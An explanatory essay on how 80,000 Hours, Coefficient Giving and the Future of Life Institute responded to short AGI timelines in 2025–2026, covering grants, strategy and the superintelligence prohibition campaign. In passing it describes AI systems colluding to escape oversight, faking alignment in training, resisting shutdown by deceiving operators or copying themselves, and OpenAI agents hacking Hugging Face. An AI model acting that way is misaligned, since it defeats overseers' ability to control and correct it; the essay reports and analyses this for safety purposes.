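The May strategy gave five reasons to focus on AI, and only the first included a date:

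1. AI is progressing rapidly.
2. It could transform the world faster than people can prepare for.
3. Human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over the future, is possible.
4. Few people work on the problem.
5. Laws, norms and institutions for AI are still taking shape, so people can influence them.

Someone who expected AGI in 2045 could accept the other four, though the last would be less urgent because governments would have time to correct early mistakes.

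This suggests that 80,000 Hours did not need to expect AGI by 2030 to justify ranking AI first. It had ranked AI first since 2016, and as recently as 2020 most of its staff expected AGI much later than 2030. But in 2025 it also decided to stop producing most new work on other problems, and it gave the nearer date as a reason to stop at that time. The fact that it kept its strategy after changing its dates is weaker evidence that this decision did not depend on the nearer date, for two reasons.

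One possible explanation for keeping the strategy is that 80,000 Hours still considered AGI by 2030 plausible. If its estimate fell from, say, 30% to 20%, the lower figure could still be high enough to justify the same strategy.

The other is that continuing a strategy requires less justification than adopting it. By 2026, 80,000 Hours had produced new material on AI and built an audience for its films, and Koehler (2026) was advertising eight more jobs. The organization might not have chosen this strategy without a belief in early AGI, even if it would now keep the strategy without that belief. The staff have not published an answer to whether they would have made the same choice in March 2025 with the probabilities they held a year later.

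Frequent reversals would also disrupt the plans of people who make long commitments based on the organization's advice. A reader once asked Todd about the complaint that 80,000 Hours often changes its career-altering recommendations. He replied that the best opportunities change over time. A strategy that does not change with every forecast spares readers some of that disruption, but it is harder to tell which forecasts it depends on.

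### A call for public pressure

Wiblin's shorter timelines did change his position on slowing AI. In 2023 he had decided not to sign the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. By August 2026 he thought the benefits of slowing AI would soon outweigh the downsides, and he wanted limits on the most dangerous kinds of research. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all wanted the world to develop the ability to coordinate a pause.

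On November 25, Wiblin (2026) published *Feel powerless about AI risk?* for people who could not switch to working on AI risk full-time. He suggested seven projects and asked readers to start one that week. They could tell friends and colleagues about their concerns, post their views on social media, or contact their elected representatives.

He argued that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, but did not yet consider it one of the most important issues. If they did, politicians would fear being blamed for failing to prevent a disaster. The US government could then stop the race to superintelligence without much difficulty. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in large buildings at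 known locations.

This argument is more persuasive about American companies than about China. Wiblin thought a treaty would be much easier to reach if China also came to see the race as too dangerous. If it did not, he suggested, the United States could share its evidence of the risks, offer concessions, make threats and, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects. He thought American agents had probably infiltrated all of those projects already, but cited no evidence. Threats and sabotage could make China less willing to trust the United States in a treaty.

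The post was Wiblin's personal view, but 80,000 Hours published it in its newsletter. The organization had already started to treat political work as a career option. By September 2026, its *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* linked to reviews of careers in AI safety advocacy and US electoral politics.

Writing to a representative takes an afternoon, so it can be worthwhile even if AGI is only a few years away. But the laws such letters are meant to bring about can take years to pass, as the EU's AI Act did, and a treaty between the United States and China would have to settle harder disputes.

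## Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving and plans for short timelines, 2025 to 2026

When 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI in March 2025, its main funder, Open Philanthropy, was trying to catch up on funding technical AI safety research. Two weeks earlier, Berger had admitted in a review of 2024 that the organization had given too little to this research. He said that it had struggled to hire senior people for the work and that its earlier technical grants had produced disappointing results. He thought staff had then been too slow to see that AI progress was making the research more valuable.

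Ajeya Cotra stopped running these grants in 2024 to track AI capabilities and plan for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. Open Philanthropy tried to replace her with a senior outsider who had long experience in technical safety, failed to hire one, and gave the job to Peter Favaloro late that year. About half of the 2024 grant money, roughly $25 million, went to benchmarks for AI agents. Governments and AI companies used some of these to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic, though the tests don't provide a way to make a dangerous model safe.

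Policy work had become harder over the same period. Berger reported that politicians were less interested in AI safety rules in 2024 than in 2023, and that a well-organized lobby now opposed such rules. He had not expected so much opposition and wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by asking for too much.

### The 2025 call for research

Open Philanthropy had begun to catch up in February 2025 with a request for proposals. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, its technical team offered about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if it received enough good applications. It had given $46 million for technical safety in all of 2024.

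Applicants began with a 300-word description of their idea. The team aimed to answer within two weeks, invite the strongest applicants to write a full proposal, and decide within about two months of their initial submission. Grants could pay for anything from computing costs to a new research organization, and most would be between $50,000 and $5 million. In its announcement on the forum LessWrong, Open Philanthropy called the request "partly an experiment" to find out how many researchers wanted funding, and encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether their project fit.

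The team listed 21 research areas in five groups.

| Group | Number of areas | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | Test whether AI systems could work together to escape human oversight |
| Sophisticated misbehavior | 5 | Study when a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training |
| Model transparency | 7 | Monitor a model's internal activity for signs of harmful behavior |
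| Trust from first principles | 2 | Estimate the chance of misbehavior too rare to find by testing |
| Other approaches | 2 | Find entirely new ways to align superintelligence |

It marked eight areas as favorites and warned that it would set a high bar for three others: more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It acknowledged that the list leaned toward subjects its evaluators already knew.

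Two scenarios guided the choice of areas. In the first, AI systems automate most office work within a few years and turn out to have goals that conflict with those of their users. In the second, such systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Many safety methods would then fail because they depend on people noticing when an AI misbehaves. Researchers could prepare for the first scenario by experimenting on existing language models. The second seemed to require a more fundamental theory of how AI systems behave, and such a theory can take decades to produce anything useful.

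The request helped raise technical giving to $157 million in 2025, more than three times the 2024 figure. Berger reported the increase in Coefficient Giving's annual letter, published in March 2026. The money went to more than 200 grants, averaging less than $800,000 each. The team had also changed its approval process for the request to make decisions faster, and other teams were considering similar changes.

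Berger's explanation was that the main obstacle to progress had changed. The field had previously lacked promising ways to study the problem. By early 2025 it had several, because AI models had become capable enough to experiment on, but it needed more money and people.

Researchers studying how to stop an AI from deceiving its overseers can only argue about what might happen until they have a model capable of such deception. They can then produce the deception in a laboratory, try a remedy and measure whether it works. This makes extra money easier to use well, since a second team can test the same remedy on other models or compare it with a different remedy. But a remedy that works on a model people can still outwit may fail on one too capable for them to outwit, so this argument supports work on the first scenario more strongly than work on the second.

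### A team for short timelines

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy also set a goal of being able to respond quickly if transformative AI turned out to be close. Claire Zabel, who had run its capacity-building grants from 2018 to 2024, started the Short Timelines Special Projects team for this purpose. According to Coefficient Giving's page *Claire Zabel*, the team looks for and carries out new initiatives that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon.

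The organization's other AI teams each cover a subject, such as technical safety or governance, and make grants for both early and late arrival of advanced AI. Zabel's team plans only for early arrival, so it has no reason to start projects that need ten years to produce results, but it can consider ones that would be useless by then. Public descriptions of the team do not name any of its projects.

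### Two new names

On October 15, 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its AI program from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that the old name had led some people to think Open Philanthropy opposed AI, or even technology in general. The organization pointed out that it also funded scientific research and campaigns for economic growth, and that it expected enormous benefits from AI if people handled it well.

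Coefficient Giving said that its priorities had not changed, that it was not leaving any area or judging grants differently, and that the "vast majority" of its AI grants would still go toward preventing catastrophes. It thought that others were neglecting this work for three reasons. Companies cannot sell the prevention of a global catastrophe, because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. Competition discourages developers from spending enough on safety, and governments had been slow to react.

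The new name also made room for work beyond avoiding the worst futures AI could bring. Open Philanthropy thought that some of the best opportunities might lie in helping humanity reach the most valuable futures that AI could make possible. It was still working out what that would involve, and expected the program to broaden over time. The announcement described no immediate change in grants, but it gave applicants notice that grants might change later.

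A month later, on November 18, the whole organization became Coefficient Giving. It had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, and the new name was meant to present it as an adviser to many large donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that it would advise them for free, and that other donors had already given more than $300 million over two years on its recommendation. Most of that money went to global health.

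Donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of a total of just over $1 billion in 2025, or about a fifth, compared with about 15% in 2024. The team that works with these donors grew from two people to ten. Berger worried that having more donors to please would tempt the organization to avoid grants that look strange, which he wanted to keep making. One donor's discomfort had already affected grantmaking in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several unusual areas.

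### Berger's letter of March 2026

Berger, who came to AI from the health and wellbeing portfolio, wrote in the March 2026 letter that he had always been glad his colleagues worked on AI risk, but at first doubted that the work was as important or tractable as they thought. At the start of each recent year, he had accepted in principle that rapid progress might continue, but still half expected it to slow. He conceded that people with short AGI timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

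He cited several kinds of evidence:

- Progress seemed to have accelerated in the previous few months, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3, after what might have been a lull in mid-2025.
- Epoch AI's index of capabilities showed no sign of slowing.
- METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete appeared to be rising faster than before. METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models.
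- AI systems were doing substantial engineering. Anthropic's Claude Code had helped to build another of the company's products, and had also helped to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run.
- Models had reached benchmark scores much earlier than most superforecasters and experts predicted. The experts had been less wrong than the superforecasters.

This is good evidence against Berger's earlier belief that progress would probably slow. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because someone who expected AGI in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2033 could have made nearly the same prediction about the models of early 2026. Most of the evidence also concerned software, where developers can train and test models most easily. Berger gave no date or probability of his own. He described continued fast progress as "the default path", and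 added in a footnote that extrapolating recent trends this way can also create financial bubbles.

Coefficient Giving planned to keep its diversified approach despite the concession. Berger wrote that it had no single theory of change for AI and would make grants that looked good across many possible futures. Its leaders were paying more attention to short timelines, and he mentioned Zabel's team as part of that.

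A simple model shows why a funder might keep spreading its money after such a change of mind. Suppose it has $100 million and must choose between work that helps only if transformative AI arrives soon and work that helps only if it arrives later. Let x be the amount in millions that goes to the first kind, and p the probability of an early arrival. If returns are logarithmic, as Open Philanthropy assumed in 2024 where it lacked good data, then

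expected benefit = p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(100 − x)

This is highest when x = 100p. A funder that raised its probability of an early arrival from 20% to 40% should move $20 million to that scenario and still spend $60 million on the later one. But if preparing for an early arrival were twice as valuable, perhaps because fewer people were doing it, the best amount to spend on it at a 40% probability would be about $57 million. The argument over diversification depends on how neglected each scenario is as well as how likely it is. Grants that help in both scenarios, which Berger preferred, make part of this choice unnecessary.

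### Whether to grow now or later

Berger warned in the letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because staff time was still the obstacle. Grantmakers could use their time to give existing grantees more money, which is quick, or to help create new organizations, which takes much more work for each dollar at first but allows larger grants later. He expected different teams to choose differently, but if they had to choose between growth in 2026 and growth in later years, he preferred later years.

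That preference may look odd after a concession about short timelines, but an invented example shows that the two can be compatible. Suppose a team could give $60 million to existing grantees this year and the same again next year. Or it could spend the first year founding organizations, give them only $20 million, and give $150 million the year after. If every dollar is equally useful, and p is now the chance that next year's money arrives too late to matter, the totals are

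existing grantees: 60 + 60 × (1 − p)

new organizations: 20 + 150 × (1 − p)

The new organizations are the better choice unless p is above about 56%. Few people who think transformative AI might arrive "in the next few years" would put the chance that high for a single year.

Berger connected this choice with a larger change in how Coefficient Giving worked. For years its staff had tried to spread money so that the last dollar did equal good in every area. He now wanted them to take more responsibility for solving a whole problem. Many of its best grants had become possible only after staff recruited a founder, and a funder that waits for applications misses such grants. But he also warned that ambitious foundations often decide they have all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors.

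Coefficient Giving needed more people for either approach. It had grown to nearly 150 employees by the end of 2024 and planned to hire about 70 more in 2026. Some candidates thought they could do as much good on the safety team of an AI company, where they might earn millions of dollars a year. Berger did not plan to match those salaries but was considering higher pay.

Three of Berger's longest-serving researchers on AI strategy had left in 2025: Joe Carlsmith and the forecasters Cotra and Davidson. Berger was very sad to lose them, but thought it a good sign that places such as Forethought and METR could now support this kind of research. Coefficient Giving could read their work and fund some of it, but it was harder to use it to choose grants. He noted that a good paper on how AI systems could do safety research is still a long way from a plan for what to fund. He listed a new internal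 research team as a possible priority for 2026.

### More than $1 billion in a year

AI giving grew dramatically in 2026, despite Berger's warning in March. By May, Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). In September, Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, who had taken over its AI work in March 2025, reported on its progress. The first row below comes from Berger's letter, and the other two from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

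| Grants for | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research alone | $46 million | $157 million | No separate figure |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

In August 2026, the organization committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. If its spending on this work reached $1 billion in one year, that would be about as much as it directed to all causes in 2025.

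Oehlsen gave two reasons for the hurry. The first was that her timelines had shortened because of rapid AI progress, AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies and her daily use of the technology. She was uncertain about these timelines and thought most of the grants would be worthwhile even if transformative AI took much longer. The second reason was that large new donations might arrive, including from AI company staff. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so funding them in 2026 would help them use more money well in 2028. This reason would apply even to a funder with long timelines, if it expected the new donors to appear.

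Staff sped up decisions by shortening investigations and removing some approvals. A typical grant now needed the agreement of only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

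Coefficient Giving recommended much larger sums for organizations it already knew. Epoch AI was to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what it had been given over the previous four, and Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. Redwood studies AI control, meaning ways to use an AI safely even if it is working against its users. Early funding had helped turn Redwood from a small research group into one that OpenAI called on after a serious incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Redwood was one of two main outside organizations that OpenAI brought in to help investigate, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

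### The grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. The grant was slightly larger than all of Coefficient Giving's technical safety giving in 2025. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides it into $108 million that the nonprofit can count on and $52 million that depends on its hiring success and computing needs. The $108 million includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and was Resolution's only funder at the start.

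Resolution wants stronger evidence that an AI is aligned than developers can get from testing it. It plans to have AI systems do much of the theoretical work under researchers' direction, and to check the theory with small and medium-sized experiments. It argues that the best models can now make real progress on theory, and that theory offers more ways to tell whether an answer is right. A mathematician can check a proof, whereas a model may score higher on a safety test without becoming any safer. Resolution's staff think superintelligence might arrive within a few years, and most theoretical research in universities moves too slowly for that.

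They also said that finding out why alignment is hard would be a useful result, which makes the grant easier to defend to someone who doubts that alignment research can succeed in time. But a correct proof may be of little use if it relies on assumptions that real AI systems do not satisfy, whether a person or an AI writes it.

The Resolution grant differed greatly from the 2025 request for proposals, which included little theoretical work and planned for most grants to be no larger than $5 million. Coefficient Giving had set a high bar for entirely new approaches to superintelligence, and the grant shows that it would fund very ambitious work when it trusted the team. It made part of the money conditional to limit its losses if Resolution failed to hire enough good researchers.

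### Project Tailwind

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving also opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organizations. Muehlhauser had explained the need for it in May. He thought dozens of useful projects did not exist, such as more specialized auditors for AI companies and technology to verify that countries are keeping an agreement on AI. His team had not received good applications to start them, so it had begun to identify gaps and recruit founders itself. It had closed a request for proposals to make time for this work.

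Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with other industries whose failures can hurt many people. Aviation has accident investigators and bodies that certify aircraft, and finance has independent auditors. AI had almost nothing of the kind until recently. Coefficient Giving planned to send out talent scouts and pay a bounty to anyone who referred a successful founder. It particularly wanted staff at leading AI companies to consider starting their own projects.

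Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant.

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea and build a team over 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organization over 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Start a very large organization, or expand a proven one |

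A team that makes fast progress with a pre-seed grant can apply for the next one after three months. Founders may pay competitive salaries. Besides charities, Coefficient Giving will consider companies that have a legal duty to pursue a public benefit. It does not promise to answer every applicant, and it filters out proposals that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be written by AI.

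The lengths of these grants show how much time Coefficient Giving thinks a new organization needs. A seed grant made at the end of 2026 would run out between mid-2028 and the end of 2029. Zabel's team was planning for the chance that transformative AI would arrive in that period.

### Objections to the pace, size and balance

In May 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the claim that a shortage of grantmakers was holding back grants. Muehlhauser had written that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the recruit this money would usually go unspent for another year. Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organizations that could each use another $10 million, including METR and MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hired people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups like these.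 He thought Coefficient Giving could do the same if this worked, and that the fund should stop if it was harmful.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organization might still be short of money. It might want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, extra money might do some good there but not enough to meet the funder's bar, or the funder's staff might not have had time to look at its latest plans. He also said that the new recruits would spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which takes longer than judging applications.

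This answers the suggestion that his team should copy the fund, but it doesn't fully address Alexander's complaint. If some organizations already meet the bar for funding and are waiting only for a review, a temporary grantmaker could reduce the backlog. Four months later, Oehlsen described shorter investigations, which suggests that Coefficient Giving came to see some of its own process as unnecessary.

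Others had found the field's grants too small and too slow. Manifold's *How to spend 100x more on safety* estimates that the world spends 100 to 1,000 times as much on AI as on making it safe. It criticizes grantmakers for being slow and for covering only a project's costs, however valuable the results. Approvals in 12 days or six weeks partly address the complaint about speed, but the ratio is harder to change. With hundreds of billions of dollars a year going into AI, $1 billion for safety still leaves it at several hundred to one.

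Making grants faster also has risks. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's post, one reader thought the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight, and wanted Coefficient Giving to explain publicly what had gone wrong before it recruited more of the field's talent. Muehlhauser had argued in the post that his colleagues had learned from more than a decade of watching which grants succeeded. But some of what they know about grantees is private, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well they have learned. Berger and Oehlsen both wanted to save time mainly on grants that had little risk or a clear case for them, and a quick decision to give $160 million to a new organization needs more justification than those grants do.

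A funder could instead wait until it knows more. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, an earlier mathematical model, supported spending more now. One reader noticed, however, that the heaviest spending in all its results began after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this cast doubt on the whole model. The heaviest spending can come that late because a growing movement can do more later, and AGI may not arrive on the most likely date. Oehlsen's argument favors spending earlier, because waiting for the field to grow makes little sense if today's grants are what make it grow.

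Funders may overlook small projects as their grants get bigger. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that established funders are best at large grants, repeat grantees and people they already know. An independent researcher who needs $30,000 to keep working for another quarter can fall outside all three categories. Project Tailwind is little help to such a researcher, since its smallest grants are $200,000. The people behind grantmaking.ai want to fill this gap with a public database where any donor can see which projects still need money. Coefficient Giving funds many small projects indirectly, through training programs such as MATS and through grantees that make their own grants.

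Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, raised a different concern about size, that independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on their market value if the next increase in safety funding depends on those companies selling shares to the public. The $1 billion for 2026 did not need such a sale, because it came from Good Ventures. But Resolution hoped to raise more money later from a mix of sources, and it mentioned the wealth of OpenAI and Anthropic as a likely part of the field's growth.

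The balance of funding within AI is also open to dispute. MIRI's leaders are pessimistic about alignment research, so they have little reason to welcome a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in it. Coefficient Giving's answer is to diversify. In 2026 it hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and it continued to fund governance research alongside its technical grants.

Coefficient Giving has so far been able to expand its funding for both AI and global health, though people who care most about global health might worry that AI will take money from their causes, as it took the attention of 80,000 Hours. Berger wrote in March that nearly all its funds had larger budgets for 2026, and Oehlsen reported significant growth in giving to global health and farm animal welfare. In October, the Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from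 its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that some of the gains from AI might pay for mosquito nets, with the amount depending on how well those investments do.

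## The Future of Life Institute's campaign to prohibit superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in 2023, began campaigning in 2025 to stop companies from building superintelligence until people know how to control it. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, responded to rapid AI progress mainly by funding more safety research.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute and runs it, set out the reasoning in March 2025. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) urged governments to "close the gates" to full AGI and superintelligence. He presented it as his own opinion, compatible with the institute's position but not an official statement of it.

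### The systems Aguirre would stop

Aguirre reads the letters AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the greatest danger comes from combining all three. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but mostly waits for instructions. His full AGI would act independently and match or beat top human experts at essentially every kind of intellectual work. This is a much higher standard than that of 80,000 Hours, which was performing as well as half of skilled adults.

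His case for stopping such systems has five premises:

1. Companies will build full AGI within a few years unless someone stops them, and it will lead to superintelligence.
2. People could not control a superintelligence.
3. No country or company can therefore win a race to build one.
4. Less dangerous AI can provide most of the benefits.
5. Governments can prevent superintelligence by limiting computation.

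To support his dates, Aguirre cited the beliefs of AI companies' leaders and forecasts on Metaculus, which he summarized as a 25% chance of AGI within one to two years and 50% within two to five. These forecasts moved later during 2025, which makes his argument less urgent but does not otherwise affect it, because if people cannot control a superintelligence, a later arrival would not change that.

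### Why he thinks control would fail

Developers can train an AI to behave as if it cares about people, but Aguirre argues they have no method for making it actually care. He compares such a system to a psychopath who knows the rules and follows them only when it is useful. Almost any goal also gives a capable system a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown. For example, a system with the goal of reducing pollution can reduce more of it if nobody can switch the system off.

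In November 2025 he developed the argument in a longer study, *Control Inversion*, which recommends no policies. It defines meaningful control as the ability to understand what the system is doing, change its goals, limit its behavior, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. It argues that people would lose this control even if the system had no wish to resist them, because it would be so much faster and more complex than they are.

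The study illustrates this with a chief executive who runs at one-fiftieth the speed of everyone else in the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff do 400 hours of work, or ten 40-hour weeks. Loyal employees would soon start working around the executive, since waiting for each decision would ruin the business. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies Aguirre wants to restrain, but he wrote in *Import AI 435* that he found the analogy "quite persuasive" (Clark, 2025). He added that problems Aguirre and others had warned about for years were now appearing in AI systems that people use.

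The analogy works best when a person has to approve every decision. It is less convincing for shutdown, which requires only one decision. A superintelligence might still prevent shutdown by deceiving its operators or copying itself elsewhere, but only if it had a goal of staying in operation. So this part of the argument assumes that alignment has failed, not just that the system is fast.

Aguirre also relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, from control theory. In his rough version, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system has ways to vary. However, a thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees with a single dial, without tracking every air molecule, because its owner cares only about the temperature. People might likewise need to control only a few things about a superintelligence, such as whether it harms anyone. But harm is much harder to measure than temperature, and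 a superintelligence, unlike air, could look for ways around the controls.

Aguirre does not claim to have a strict proof. *Control Inversion* accepts that developers might, in theory, keep control of systems whose safety they had verified mathematically and whose abilities they expanded very gradually. In the earlier essay, he conceded that a world full of powerful AI that nobody controls might turn out to be good for people. He objected that the future would then belong to the machines, and that nobody had asked humanity whether it wanted this.

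Aguirre's claim about the race follows from his claim about control. A country that built an obedient AGI first would still have to stop its rivals from building their own. Those rivals would expect this and have a strong motive to sabotage or attack the project. If the race continued instead, each side would give up caution to move faster until the AI escaped control. Aguirre acknowledges that countries could create a shared institution to develop AGI, but says none exists that all of them would trust.

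### Limits on computation

Aguirre proposed enforcing the prohibition through chips, because the most capable models need thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies make. Developers would have to report any model that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or ran at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. No model could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, which was more than any had used by early 2025, or run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Security features in the chips would help enforce these limits, for instance by blocking connections to unapproved chips or by stopping a chip after a set amount of work until a regulator renewed its license.

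The limit on speed is meant to keep AI from thinking much faster than people can follow. By Aguirre's estimates, a model like the original GPT-4 needs at most about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to keep up with a person reading or writing, so the cap of 10²⁰ would let it run at 10,000 times that speed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 needed roughly 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve difficult puzzles at human speed, so it would already be at the limit. But if engineers made such a model ten times as efficient, the cap would let it solve them ten times as fast as a person.

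Better algorithms would weaken the training limit in the same way. If their efficiency keeps tripling each year, a developer using 10²⁷ FLOP after five years could achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start. To hold capabilities constant, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Aguirre acknowledges this problem, and also that cheaper hardware would gradually bring smaller groups of chips under the rules. He sees the caps as a way to gain time.

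Aguirre wanted legal liability to take effect sooner, because regulation can take years to pass, as the EU's AI Act did. A developer whose system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be responsible for any harm it caused, even without negligence, and executives could be personally liable. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that its system lacked one of the three properties or that people could reliably control it. Lawsuits might deter a company from releasing a reckless product, but no court could award damages after human extinction, so he wanted licensing to follow, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems.

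### The October 2025 statement and the 2023 pause letter

In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports its development. The statement is narrower than Aguirre's essay because it leaves out AGI, and it differs from the pause letter in almost every clause.

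| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| When | Immediately | No date |
| For how long | At least six months | Until both conditions hold |
| Who should act | AI labs, or governments if the labs did not act quickly | Not specified |
| How others could check | The pause should be public and verifiable | Not specified |
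| What should happen meanwhile | Labs and outside experts write safety protocols | Not specified |
| The public's role | None in ending the pause | Must strongly support development before it goes ahead |

The pause letter would have interrupted the companies' main work immediately, but the 2025 statement might not interrupt anything for years if superintelligence is still far away. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence soon, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development in the near term.

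But the statement's terms would be much harder to satisfy. A company could have waited out the six-month pause, whereas the prohibition would stay in place until its opponents had persuaded both scientists and the public. The statement sets no threshold for either. A reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met such a standard.

The campaign's definition of superintelligence varied. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most". A system that significantly outperformed all humans on 60% of cognitive tasks would meet only the press release's definition.

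The signatories were more varied than those of the pause letter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, signed alongside Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump. Other signatories included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. This was more than twice as many as the pause letter had.

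Signatories disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. Stuart Russell, who had also signed the pause letter, said that it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence.

### What the polling showed

The institute released a poll with the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults. The firm recruited them by text message and through an online panel between September 29 and October 5. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

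| View on development | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| It should never happen | 17% | 30% |
| It should wait until AI is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| In between ("ambiguous") | 22% | 16% |
| It should follow normal business processes or go as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

The institute's main figure, 64%, is the sum of the first two answers about superhuman AI. Its paper *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

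Tegmark claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but his figure includes everyone outside that 5%, including people with no clear view and about 11% who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes.

Many respondents agreed with several policies at once. "Regulation like software" was among the three most popular approaches, ahead of an immediate pause, which 64% supported. Since 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, at least 37% (73 + 64 − 100) must have supported both that and software-style regulation, although governments regulate most software lightly. People clearly wanted more rules, but the poll is weaker evidence of support for any particular rule.

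Respondents read descriptions that mentioned both benefits and risks. They also read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks, which could have made some people more cautious. Solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI according to 67% of respondents, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to. Among those who knew the most about current AI, 79% called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew the least.

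Other surveys found less concern when they did not ask about superintelligence directly. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that American adults had mixed views of AI's implications. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), research by the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety group founded by marketers, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships. People can oppose superintelligence in a poll without basing their vote on it.

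### Objections to a prohibition

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the statement counterproductive. He argued that it was easy to sign only because it left out how a prohibition would work, and that any real version would require a global body with dangerous amounts of power. He also did not see how existing AI research could continue under a rule that required proof of safety first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

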